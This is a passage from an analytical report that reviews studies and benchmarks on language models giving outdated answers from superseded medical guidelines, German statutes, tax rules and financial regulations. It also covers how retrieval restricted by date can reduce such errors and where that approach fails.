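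The counts show that the old text is in the training data, but not that it causes outdated answers. The researchers could do this count only for OLMo 2, which is also one of the two models that scored higher on the newer verdicts. A better test would compare, for each question, how often the old and new reviews appear in the data with the verdict the model gives.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* tested several of OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's LLaMA models on COVID-19 treatment recommendations that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline. It used 363 automatically generated multiple-choice questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose training data end before June 2023, did significantly worse than models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B all scored above 90%.

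The researchers conclude that more recent training data, rather than size alone, explain the improvement. However, the newer models are also more capable in general, and LLaMA-3.3-70B has more than five times as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B. All the questions concern recommendations that have changed. Testing the older models on unchanged recommendations as well would have shown how much of the gap comes from general ability.

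The sharp rise and the gradual decline are compatible because the COVID-19 study compares different models on one guideline, while TempoMed-Bench compares guidelines of different ages within each model. People also wrote an unusual amount about COVID-19 treatment, so a model could have learned the new advice from the many texts published within months. A specialist society's guideline on a rarer disease may take years to be covered as widely.

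GPT-4o scored over 90% on COVID-19 and 45% on TempoMed-Bench, but the gap narrows if we leave out TempoMed-Bench responses that were invalid or "I do not know". GPT-4o was right on 83% of the remaining questions.

### Questions about earlier guidelines

Guan and colleagues also tested whether models can recall earlier guidelines, as someone auditing past care would need them to. They changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, so the superseded recommendation became the correct answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of their accuracy on the current guidelines.

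This looks like recency bias, which language models also showed with older Chinese law. The researchers suggest that models may forget historical knowledge during training. The questions may also contribute, because a language model wrote each description to fit the current guideline, and only the year changed. In the radiotherapy example, the description would still point towards the newer recommendation.

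Another experiment used guidelines with exactly two versions. For every year from 2000 to 2026, the researchers asked the model whether it agreed with a recommendation according to the latest guideline on or before that year. Ideally, the model would accept the old recommendation until the year of the revision and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this in only 3.6% of cases (apparently 2 out of 55). In 78%, its answers followed no consistent pattern.

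That result probably makes the models look worse than they are. To match the ideal pattern, a model must accept the old recommendation even in years before the older guideline existed, when the correct answer is "no."

Guan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to ToolUniverse and Biomni, two systems that can search for medical literature. The accuracies below are higher than in the earlier table, apparently because they exclude invalid answers and answers of "I do not know".

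| Model and search system | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

Search helped most when GPT-5 used ToolUniverse, especially on questions about earlier guidelines, but it still got nearly half of those questions wrong. On questions about current guidelines, two of the four combinations did slightly worse than the model alone. In one failure, the system found the right guideline but also retrieved other web pages, and the researchers think the conflicting information misled the model.

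### Invented outdated advice

Wu and colleagues tested seven models on a dataset called DriftMedQA. They took 195 current recommendations, mostly from guidelines on HIV and diabetes, and wrote an incompatible "pseudo-outdated" version of each by hand. These versions could change an age limit, a diagnostic threshold, the strength of the advice or the treatment itself, for example by replacing lifelong monitoring with short-term surveillance. A language model then turned the recommendations into 4,290 clinical scenarios, many with an added complication such as a patient's self-diagnosis. The seven models had to accept or reject the advice in each scenario.

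GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations and rejected 39.5% of the invented ones, so it must have accepted both versions in at least half of the pairs, although they contradict each other. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 92% of the current recommendations and rejected 28% of the invented ones. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the invented recommendations, the highest rate of any model tested.

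These results are weaker evidence about staleness than tests with real revisions, because most of the "outdated" rules never appeared in any guideline. A model that accepts those rules can't have learned them from old guidelines.

One likely explanation is that models tend to agree with advice that sounds plausible. A model that accepted everything would score 100% on the current recommendations and 0% on the invented ones, for an average of 50%. GPT-4o had the best average, at 65%. This problem matters in practice because a doctor who describes an old treatment plan and asks whether it is still appropriate may get a "yes". But DriftMedQA does not measure how often a model would suggest the old plan without being prompted with it.

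### Following guidelines in clinical cases

Doctors and patients rarely offer a model two versions of a recommendation to choose from. In *Rapid improvement in ability of AI to reason using clinical guidelines*, Khattak and Townend (2026) asked 17 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which drugs to prescribe in 201 scenarios. The scenarios were based on 43 NICE guidelines and covered conditions such as heart failure and diabetes. An automated system checked 118,992 drug recommendations against the guidelines.

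GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model from 2022, had an F1 score of 32.1%. GPT-4 Turbo, the best from 2023, reached 45.7%, and OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, reached 73.0%. The F1 score here falls when a model leaves out a drug that the guideline recommends or adds one that it does not. Accuracy was lower for patients with several diseases, and even the best models occasionally suggested dangerous treatments. All the most recent models improved when given the latest recommendations.

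This is good evidence of progress in following guidelines, but it is little evidence about whether the models' knowledge is out of date. OpenAI designed o1-preview to reason at length before answering, which would help with complicated patients even if its knowledge were no newer. The results do not count drugs that an earlier NICE guideline recommended separately from other mistakes. The models did better when given the guidelines, which suggests that they lacked some of the content, but they may never have learned the old version either.

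#### CPGBench

Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested guideline use on a much larger scale in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*. Their benchmark, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025 by organisations in nine countries and regions and by two international bodies. For each recommendation, the language model DeepSeek-R1 wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies it to a patient. The researchers then tested eight models in two ways:

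- In the detection test, the model reads the whole conversation, identifies any clinical recommendations in it and names the guidelines they come from.
- In the adherence test, the conversation stops just before the clinician applies the recommendation. The model writes the next reply, and GPT-4o judges whether the reply contains the recommendation.

| Model | Identifies the recommendation | Names the guideline | Follows the recommendation |
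|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

The gap was wider for 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could cause death or severe harm within hours or days. GPT-5 identified 86.9% of these and followed 61.3%.

Tan and colleagues interpret the gap as the difference between knowing a guideline and applying it. However, the detection test measures knowledge only loosely, because the recommendation is already in the conversation. A model can identify it by reading carefully, without having seen the guideline before. Naming the guideline requires memory, and scores on that task are far lower. DeepSeek-R1 may also have had an advantage in detection, since it wrote the conversations.

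The adherence scores depend heavily on how the judge treats partial answers. Human reviewers gave half marks to about 44% of a sample of replies. GPT-4o, which could only pass or fail a reply, failed more than half of these. A reply can also fail because the model asked the patient another question before giving advice, which a careful doctor might also do.

Low adherence therefore does not measure staleness, and a model may sometimes lose marks for being up to date. The researchers excluded guidelines marked as archived and kept all others from 2015 onwards. Some of these recommendations may since have changed, in which case the current answer would be marked wrong. This has happened with another test, MedGUIDE. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on current cancer guidelines, and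 its score fell on the lung-cancer part of the test, where the answer key was largely out of date.

CPGBench also shows that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, sometimes gave the advice in guidelines published later. Tan and colleagues examined 20 such cases and found several reasons. Some new guidelines repeat old advice, such as the recommendation that everyone aged six months or older have a yearly influenza vaccination. Other advice was already in the research literature or required only common sense. In one case, the judge was too lenient, because the guideline recommended a specific drug for a cancer of the eye and GPT-4o had only mentioned immunotherapy as a possibility.

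New recommendations are often based on research that was published before them. A model's training data may therefore include the trials behind a guideline issued after its cutoff, which may help explain why accuracy on TempoMed-Bench does not fall sharply at that point.

### How far the results agree

Khattak and Townend found rapid improvement across successive generations of models. This is consistent with the finding that models know recent guidance less well, because each generation can do better overall than the last and still know the guidelines of 2015 better than those of its own release year. The TempoMed-Bench results suggest that outdated knowledge may account for a larger share of errors as models improve, because other kinds of error become rarer faster.

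The studies differ more on the size of the problem. TempoMed-Bench gives the most useful estimate, because its wrong options include a real earlier recommendation. GPT-5 chose that option in 15% of its answers. MedChangeQA's scores are too close to guessing to confirm or refute this figure. The COVID-19 study suggests that the rate can be much lower for a well-known subject, since GPT-5's total error rate there was below 10%.

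The three tests of real revisions deliberately ask about recommendations that changed, and most recommendations stay the same for years, so none of these figures is the share of all medical answers that are stale. In the Spanish project described earlier, 22% of recommendations potentially needed an update after four to five years. If a model gave stale answers to 15% of questions about those recommendations, and none to questions about the rest, about 3% of its answers would be stale. This estimate is only an illustration because it combines very different studies. The real share could be higher if doctors mostly ask about treatments that have recently changed, or lower if they use a system that searches the current guidelines.

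GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the most capable model tested on TempoMed-Bench, the COVID-19 questions or CPGBench. Newer models have later training cutoffs and may do better on the same questions, but guidelines have also changed since GPT-5's release. To find out whether out-of-date recommendations are becoming less common, researchers would need to test each new model on guideline revisions from the year or two before its release.

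### Evidence of harm to patients

None of these studies documents a stale answer harming a patient. Their main experiments used written questions, invented scenarios or simulated conversations, so they could not have found such a case. The dangerous treatments that Khattak and Townend mention were suggested for fictional patients, and the researchers do not say whether any earlier guideline had recommended them.

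The lack of documented cases does not show that stale answers are harmless. To prove harm, an investigator would need to know what the model answered, which version of the guideline applied that day and whether the doctor acted on the answer. They would also have to show that the treatment the guideline then recommended would have led to a better outcome. If nobody saved the model's answer, the case would look like any other in which a doctor followed an old guideline.

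## Superseded rules in tax, legal and financial answers

Stale answers are easier to identify in law and tax than in medicine, because the facts of a case usually include the date that determines which version of a rule applies. The most detailed test for such answers is the German study that the earlier examples of the emailed tenancy objection and the police blood sample came from.

### How the German study works

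Prior and colleagues took provisions from Germany's civil code, code of criminal procedure, building code, commercial code, income tax act and fiscal code, which covers tax procedure. Germany has no official machine-readable database of earlier statutory wording, so they used buzer.de, a private website that keeps dated versions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions with model answers, and a lawyer and two senior law students kept 312 of them. They rejected questions mainly because the amendment had changed only the wording, both versions led to the same result, the question contained several separate issues, or the model answer got the law wrong.

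The 312 questions fall into three groups:

- 115 concern events governed by an amendment that took effect after 1 November 2024. A model that has learned only the older version will tend to give a stale answer.
- 113 concern events that happened before an amendment, so the older version governs. These test for recency bias.
- 84 also concern earlier events, but the answer depends on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

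The researchers tested each model with no documents, with web search, and with two retrieval methods restricted by date. In both methods, a program finds the date in the question and discards every version of the law that was not in force then. One method then picks the passages closest in meaning to the question. The other shows the model the statute's table of contents and lets it choose which sections to read.

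In the tenancy case, the tenant emails his objection in February 2025. A model that has learned only the old signature requirement will call the objection invalid. If the model can search the web, the result depends on whether it finds the new wording or an older page. With the date-restricted methods, the program takes February 2025 from the question and removes the old version of the provision from the collection, so the model can receive only the version of the provision in force since 1 January 2025, which accepts an email.

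A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on the outcome, the reasoning, the provisions cited and the version applied. An answer can score high on the outcome and low on the reasoning, for example if it says the email was valid because no landlord may ever insist on a signature, a reason that neither version of the law supports. To check the scoring, a legal expert independently marked 192 of the answers. The expert and the model agreed most on the outcome (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and least on the provisions cited (0.55).

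### Results on recent amendments

The table shows how often two models got full marks on the 115 questions about recent amendments.

| Model and setting | Outcome | Version | Reasoning | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no documents | 40% | 14% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 17% | 3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, closest passages | 83% | 75% | 50% | 1 |
| GPT-5.1, table of contents | 83% | 73% | 46% | 2 |
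| Claude Sonnet 3.7, no documents | 24% | 5% | 0% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 56% | 17% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, closest passages | 87% | 70% | 51% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, table of contents | 83% | 71% | 50% | 2 |

Without documents, GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome far more often than it applied the right version of the rule. Prior and colleagues explain that many of the questions have only two possible answers, such as "lawful" or "unlawful", so guessing would be right half the time on those. GPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 40% of the time. We would expect a rate below half from a model that often applies the old rule, because the experts kept only questions where the old rule gives a different result.

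The researchers conclude that the models confidently applied superseded provisions in most cases and rarely signalled uncertainty. That describes GPT-5.1 better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which refused to answer 19% of the questions. The prompt complicates this comparison because it told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these were insufficient, but in this setting none were provided. Refusing was arguably the correct response, so the number of refusals may measure how literally a model follows instructions rather than whether it can detect that its knowledge is out of date.

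The study does not count how many wrong answers match the superseded rule. Date-restricted retrieval raised GPT-5.1's score for the outcome by 43 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 3.7's by about 60, but not all of that gain comes from replacing an old rule with a new one, because retrieval also supplies the wording of provisions that never changed. When the researchers removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially, but they give no figures. Testing the same models on unamended provisions would have helped to distinguish stale answers from errors caused by a generally weak knowledge of German law.

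Even with the right version available, both models fell short of full marks for the outcome on 13% to 17% of the questions, and for the reasoning on about half. The two date-restricted methods did about equally well, so using the right version seems to matter more than how the program searches within it.

These figures do not estimate how often a lawyer would get a stale answer. The researchers chose these two models because their training data end before the amendments, and every question concerns a change that affects the result. Newer models may have learned the 2025 tenancy rule in training, so they would need testing on later amendments. The results also combine all six statutes, so they do not show whether tax law is harder than the rest.

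### Results on cases under older law

Newer models answered the questions about earlier events, to test whether a model whose training data probably included the current rule can set it aside. In one question, an auditor negligently approves a company's faulty accounts in March 2020, and the company loses €1.2 million. The commercial code then limited an auditor's liability for negligence to €1 million for a company of this type, so the company can recover €1 million. The limit is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies the current version would answer that the company can recover its full loss.

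The table shows how often each model got full marks for the outcome.

| Model | Provisions needed | No documents | Web search | Closest passages | Table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | One | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | Several | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
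| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Web search helped Claude Opus 4.5 a lot but did not improve GPT-5.2's outcomes, even though GPT-5.2 applied the right version more often (45% with search against 35% without, on the single-provision questions). DeepSeek V3.2 had no search tool of its own, so the researchers' software ran the searches and passed it short extracts. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those of the other two models.

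Some failures here are refusals rather than recency bias. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 single-provision questions when it had no documents. GPT-5.2 refused 20 of the 84 harder questions when it received the closest passages, compared with 3 when it received nothing, perhaps because the program had not found every provision the case required. When GPT-5.2 did answer with those passages, it was right 75% of the time.

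To look for recency bias more directly, Prior and colleagues split these questions at October 2014, the midpoint of the period they cover. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (out of 1) on the later cases. In the other settings, the gap was only about 0.05 and was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that search engines favour current versions of the law. Another possibility is that few websites still show the 2006 wording of a provision, so the model may not find it. Prior and colleagues describe their evidence for recency bias as mixed. The effect was much clearer in the Chinese benchmark described earlier.

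The date-restricted methods also benefited because every question contains the date that determines the right version. In practice, a client who asks whether an auditor must pay for a loss may not mention when the audit took place.

### Errors when the model has the text

A model can also apply a rule to the wrong period even when it has the current text. Suppose a new duty to report certain transactions starts in January 2027. A model that reads the rule might apply it to a transaction in December 2026, before the duty existed. This error comes from overlooking the effective date, not from outdated knowledge.

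*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) presents a benchmark of 406 questions about documents from India's securities regulator and its central bank. Indian financial rules suit a test about dates because the regulators often amend them through chains of circulars, and the benchmark's documents span 1992 to 2026. Each question comes with the text needed to answer it. For 78 questions, the model must put events in order, work out which version of a rule was in force at a given time, or calculate the time between two dates. For another 62, it must decide whether passages from two instruments contradict each other, which can involve noticing that a later circular has replaced an earlier one. The rest are about interpretation and arithmetic.

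Pall scored the answers of twelve models both with a program that compared each answer with a reference text and with a language model as judge. The models scored between 75% and 90% with the program and between 87% and 95% with the judge, and the ranking changed almost completely. For example, the program gives no credit for a correctly calculated dividend written as "19,000 crore" if the reference text is "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B came last under the program's scoring, but the judge accepted 94% of the answers that the program had marked wrong.

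These scores do not measure how often models rely on outdated memory, because the models were given the text. They also do not measure the rate of date errors, because they combine questions about dates with arithmetic and interpretation. The benchmark is useful here mainly as a warning that a test can count many differences in format as errors. Counting the errors that come from old rules requires first checking which answers are wrong.

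### Chatbots and tax returns

The US tax authority has a chatbot for people who owe tax. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), describes many faults in the chatbot, but none of the examples involves a superseded rule. The auditors followed 206 paths through the chatbot's menus in March 2025 and found that 29 of the responses (14%) needed improvement. Some linked to pages that no longer worked, and one offered a form to download without explaining how to fill it in. The auditors also typed in 53 search terms. For 44 of them, the chatbot either failed to recognise the term or gave an inadequate response, and in some cases it displayed programming code.

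The chatbot returns answers that staff prepared in advance and does not use generative AI, so old training data cannot make its answers stale. Staff could still forget to revise an answer, and the tax authority might take a long time to notice. TIGTA found that the authority had not assessed the accuracy of its chat applications. The chatbot prompted users at the end of a session to say whether the information had been helpful, but nobody collected or read the replies. The tax authority has since reported that it corrected the broken links and inadequate responses.

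General-purpose chatbots do badly at preparing whole tax returns. Futurism describes a test in which the *New York Times* gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok details of invented taxpayers from the training materials of TaxSlayer, a tax-preparation service. The chatbots miscalculated the tax owed by more than $2,000 on average. They chose the wrong forms, filled them in incorrectly and made mistakes in key calculations. They did better when given very specific instructions, such as where to enter each piece of information on each form.

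Futurism's account does not break down the $2,000 by cause. The improvement with better instructions suggests that much of the trouble lay in handling the forms, but an outdated amount or tax rate could have contributed. One outdated figure may add little. If a model used the original 2025 standard deduction of $15,000 instead of the revised $15,750, it would overstate the tax by $165 for a single person taxed at 22% on the difference. Missing a whole new deduction could cause a larger error.

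Companies that sell tax software say their own AI avoids these problems. Lisa Greene-Lewis of Intuit, which makes TurboTax, told CBS News that the company's models are up to date with the latest tax code and that tax professionals validate them. Futurism reports that an earlier Intuit chatbot often gave irrelevant or wrong answers. Neither account includes figures on how often Intuit's tools apply an old rule.

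### Questions about personal finance

In September 2026, news outlets reported that AI models get most financial questions wrong. The claim comes from *Artificial Authority* (2026), a study by Saturn, a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers and so has a commercial interest in the result. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, an experienced paraplanner tested 18 models on 121 questions about British personal finance, asking each question five times. Paraplanners prepare research and recommendations for financial advisers. To pass, an answer had to include every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential. The 17 current models passed 43% of the time, an average from which Saturn excluded the one retired model.

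Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports how Saturn classified some of the failures. The last column below is each share multiplied by the overall failure rate of 57%, assuming that the classification covers the same 17 models.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
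| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Gave out-of-date regulatory guidance | 2.3% | 1% |
| Other failures, which Randall does not break down | 36.1% | 21% |

Outdated guidance therefore accounts for a small share of the failures, and for only about one answer in 76. The real share could be higher, because the remaining 36.1% of failures may include old tax rates or limits that Saturn classified as something else. If all of those failures were stale and each failure had only one type, old rules would explain 38% of the total. This is very unlikely, since that group probably also includes arithmetic errors. The most common problem was omission, which strict marking makes more frequent because a correct but incomplete explanation fails just as a completely wrong one does.

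The contrast with the German study is mostly due to how the researchers chose their questions. Prior and colleagues asked only about provisions that had changed, whereas Saturn asked about debts, student loans, mortgages and other common subjects, for which many of the essential facts have probably stayed the same for years.

Financial planning also raises a problem that the division into stale answers and recency bias does not fully cover. 聯合新聞網's *研究：AI模型回答財務問題出錯率高 表現最優的是這款*, a Taiwanese article based on *Financial Times* coverage of the Saturn study, reports that some answers ignored changes to tax rules that were about to take effect. Such an answer describes today's law correctly, but it can still be bad advice for someone who plans to take money from a pension in two years, because the law in force on the date of the withdrawal will apply.

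#### Old tax rates and false premises

Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 questions each and found clearer examples of outdated information. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, both quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT referred a user looking for lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. On another question, Copilot correctly said that the government would cut the yearly allowance for tax-free savings accounts, known as ISAs.

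The three outdated answers make up 4% of the 75 that the researchers collected. This is a minimum, because Which? found outdated information in "several cases" but does not give a total. The figure is broadly in line with Saturn's, although Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. OpenAI said it got different results when it tested the questions in ChatGPT with search switched on. However, search alone does not prevent the problem, because AI Overviews are part of a search engine.

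Other errors in the test did not come from outdated information. ChatGPT described a savings product that does not exist, and three of the tools gave information about travel insurance that would not apply in Britain. ChatGPT and Gemini gave 60 to 180 days as the period of medical history that insurers review, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. The 60-to-180-day period is an American rule, and newer training data would not necessarily correct the error.

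An incorrect amount is not necessarily an old one either. For *Can you trust AI?*, an earlier test for the same organisation, Laughlin asked ChatGPT how to invest a yearly ISA allowance of £25,000. The allowance was £20,000, but ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure. The allowance had never been £25,000, so ChatGPT had accepted a false premise rather than given a stale answer. The medical models had similarly accepted invented recommendations that sounded plausible.

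### Why tax is hard for memory and for search

Several tax years are usually in use at once. In October 2026, an American might be finishing a 2025 return under an extended deadline, making estimated payments for 2026 and correcting a mistake in a 2023 return. Each year has its own amounts, which remain correct for that year.

These amounts are hard for a model to recall because the training data contain nearly the same sentence for every year, with a different number. The model has to connect each amount with its year, which models often do badly, as the earlier questions about company revenue showed. Sometimes even the year is not enough, because an amount can change mid-year, as the 2025 standard deduction did.

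Search engines also have difficulty separating current rules from superseded ones. The tax authority has to keep pages for earlier years online, and these are official and use the same terms as the current pages, so neither relevance nor source reliability distinguishes them. A query without a year may match all of them about equally well.

Even a model that finds the current official page may misread it. Julie Siegel, a former deputy chief of staff at the Treasury Department, told CBS News that a model might see the heading "No tax on overtime" on a tax form and wrongly conclude that nobody owes tax on overtime pay. She was describing a risk and gave no figures for how often it happens.

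The correct capital gains rate depends on the date of the sale. The British rates changed in October 2024, partway through the tax year, which runs from 6 April to 5 April. A person who sold shares in September 2024 and again in January 2025 would need the old rates for the first sale and the new rates for the second, on the same tax return. The rates that Which? found in Copilot and Google's AI Overviews were out of date for someone asking about a sale today, but would have been right for the September sale.

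## Why supplying the current document does not guarantee a current answer

A system that uses retrieval can still answer from an old rule, and this can happen in several ways. Suppose that in August 2025 a pharmacist asks a hospital's AI assistant whether a patient must join the restricted programme before starting clozapine. The programme ended that June, so the assistant should say no and remind the pharmacist that the warning about low white blood cells still applies.

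Software splits the hospital's documents into passages and stores them in an index before anyone asks a question. When the pharmacist asks one, the software searches the index, ranks the passages and gives the language model only the few ranked highest.

### How an old rule reaches the answer

The index may be out of date. If the hospital copies drug labels into it every three months and last did so in May, the index does not contain the new label. The assistant will then cite an official label for its wrong answer, which gives the pharmacist less reason to doubt it.

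If the index holds both labels, the search may return the old one. Many systems convert the question and each passage into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and return the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. Two versions of a label share most of their wording, so their vectors are close. The old label may even match better here, because the question is about joining the programme, which the new label may not mention. Searching by meaning is therefore especially risky when an authority has abolished a rule rather than changed it.

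The ranking may favour a recent date over relevant content. If someone re-dated a web page last week without correcting its description of the programme, that page could rank above the new label.

The model often receives both the outdated and the current version of a document. It can choose between them if they carry dates, but splitting a document into passages tends to separate the text from the dated title page. Conflicting pages may have misled one of the search systems on TempoMed-Bench.

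The model may also ignore the new label and answer from its training data, because those data contain years of text about the programme. Or it may merge the two versions and tell the pharmacist, for instance, that the patient need not join the programme but the pharmacy must still check blood tests through it.

These failures need different repairs, even when they lead to the same wrong advice. A record of the passages the model received helps to tell them apart. If the new label is missing from the record, the fault lies in the index, the search or the ranking; otherwise, it lies in how the model used the label.

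### Date labels and ranking

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how much a date label alone affects ranking. Seven language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, each ranked 100 passages by relevance for each of 129 web-search queries. The researchers then added an invented publication date to the start of each passage, in one-year steps from 1926 for the top-ranked passage to 2025 for the last, and had the models rank the list again.

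In the second ranking, the top ten passages were on average 0.8 to 4.8 years newer than in the first, depending on the model and the set of queries. One passage moved 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected, and GPT-4o's top ten became about 1.3 years newer.

Part of this shift may come from reranking alone. The ten passages initially ranked highest had the ten oldest dates, so moving any other passage into the top ten would make it newer on average. A second round of ranking could do that even if the passages had no dates.

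A simpler experiment used pairs of passages that human assessors had judged equally relevant. A model picked the more relevant one, and the researchers then labelled its choice with the date 1980 and the other passage with 2025. Llama-3-8B reversed its preference in 25% of cases, Llama-3-70B in 21% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%. Some of these reversals could come from the added text rather than the year. Putting the recent date on the preferred passage instead would have helped separate the two effects.

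A preference for recent dates would often help the pharmacist, but it would hurt an auditor who needs the 2024 label. It also favors pages whose date has changed but whose substance has not. Fang and colleagues note that most updates to web pages are minor edits, which still reset the "last updated" date. The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier and the queries were general, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current medical or legal systems.

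### Restricting the search by date

A system can avoid much of this by removing the wrong versions before it searches, as the date-restricted methods in the German study did. Prior and colleagues conclude that legal systems should treat validity in time as a hard constraint, meaning a condition that every passage must meet rather than one factor in the ranking. The procedure is as follows:

1. Store every version of each rule with a start date s and an end date e, the first day on which it no longer applies. Leave e blank while the version is in force.
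2. Extract the governing date t from the question.
3. Keep only the versions in force on that date, which are those with s ≤ t < e or with s ≤ t and no end date.
4. Search the versions that remain.
5. Give the model the best passages, and have it cite the version and its dates in the answer.

The old clozapine label has an end date of 13 June 2025, so the software excludes it for the pharmacist's question in August 2025 but keeps it for an auditor reviewing a prescription from March 2024. The software needs to filter by date before it searches. Otherwise, its ten best matches might all be expired labels, and removing them would leave the model with nothing to read.

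#### Where the procedure breaks

Many questions do not state the date that determines which version of a document applies. If the system assumes today's date, it will be right for most doctors but not for an auditor reviewing an earlier period. It could ask, but the user may not know which date matters. Other questions contain several dates, and the system has to choose among them. For example, a question about a loan dispute might mention when the borrower signed, when a payment fell due and when the lender sued.

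Dates in the documents cause similar problems. A medical society may publish a new guideline without formally withdrawing the old one, so someone has to decide when the old one stopped applying. The date on a document may also differ from the date it takes effect. For example, the tax act signed in July 2025 increased the standard deduction for the whole 2025 tax year. A system that stored the signing date as the start date would give the old amount to someone asking about income from March.

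Transitional provisions are harder to handle, because they let an old rule continue to apply to some cases after a new one takes effect. Suppose a new cap on late fees starts in January but exempts existing loans. The filter would remove the version that governs a fee charged in March on an older loan. A newer law can also govern earlier events, under the exceptions that Huang and colleagues describe. Start and end dates cannot represent either situation, so the system would also have to store which cases each version covers, or at least include transitional provisions in every search.

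The filter cannot settle disagreements between authorities either. In February 2026, for example, the conflicting vaccine schedules of the US government and the American Academy of Pediatrics would both have passed the date check. The system therefore needs to record who issued each document and tell the user whose advice it is giving. If a court suspends a rule and a higher court restores it, the rule has two separate periods of validity, so the system needs to store more than one pair of dates for it.

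### When the model has the right documents

Even a perfect filter only gives the model the right text. In *Time Present and Time Past*, Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) measured how well nine models use that text. Their benchmark, TIDE, has 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Amendments to these rules typically specify what they replace and when they take effect, so a careful reader can work out which version applies.

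The models answered from memory, with retrieval, and with the documents the researchers had used to write each question. The retrieval software searched by meaning, ignored dates and supplied up to ten clauses. The table gives results for GPT-5.2, which had the best average with the source documents (68.5%).

| Task | From memory | With retrieval | With source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value set by one named document | 42% | 88% | 87% |
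| Find the value in force on a given date | 46% | 67% | 75% |
| Find the value in force some time after a given date | 11% | 32% | 60% |
| Put amendments in chronological order | 26% | 31% | 66% |
| Answer correctly despite a wrong version in the prompt | 2% | 22% | 27% |

The model may never have learned any version of these rules, so its scores with retrieval and with the document supplied are more informative than its scores from memory. When the answer was in one document, retrieval did as well as supplying the document. Retrieval did much worse when the task was to put amendments in order, probably because the ten retrieved clauses rarely covered the whole history. The search software did not use dates, so a better search might close some of that gap.

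GPT-5.2 fell short of full marks on a quarter of the questions about a given date even though it had the source documents, so better search would not fix the errors in the last column. It did worse when it had to calculate the date first, for example from "three years later". This means the second step of the date-restricted procedure, extracting the governing date, can fail even when the question contains the information needed to work it out.

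In the last task, the prompt confidently stated the wrong version, as it might if a user pasted in an old rule. No model scored above 28%, even with the source documents. Sobhani and colleagues interpret this partly as a tendency to rely on memory over the supplied text. But the false statement was in the prompt, so the task shows that users can easily mislead models, not that models rely on what they learned in training over the supplied text. Testing that would require supplying only the new version and counting how often the model gives the old one. The scoring was also strict, because an answer that rejected the false statement but left out a required date did not get full marks.

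### ChronoEvo: applying a revised recommendation

ChronoEvo, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests the last step, in which the model turns new text into advice. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the guideline series in TempoMed-Bench for pairs in which one guideline directly revised another. GPT-5 then extracted the changed recommendations and, in a separate step, checked them against both guidelines. This left 1,709 revisions from 275 series, which the researchers sorted into 12 types, such as a new dose, a wider group of eligible patients or the removal of a recommendation.

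The study has three conditions:

- With full evidence, the model receives the old recommendation and passages from the new guideline, both with their years, and must update the recommendation.
- With the old recommendation only, it must say what current guidance recommends.
- With neither, it answers the same question from memory.

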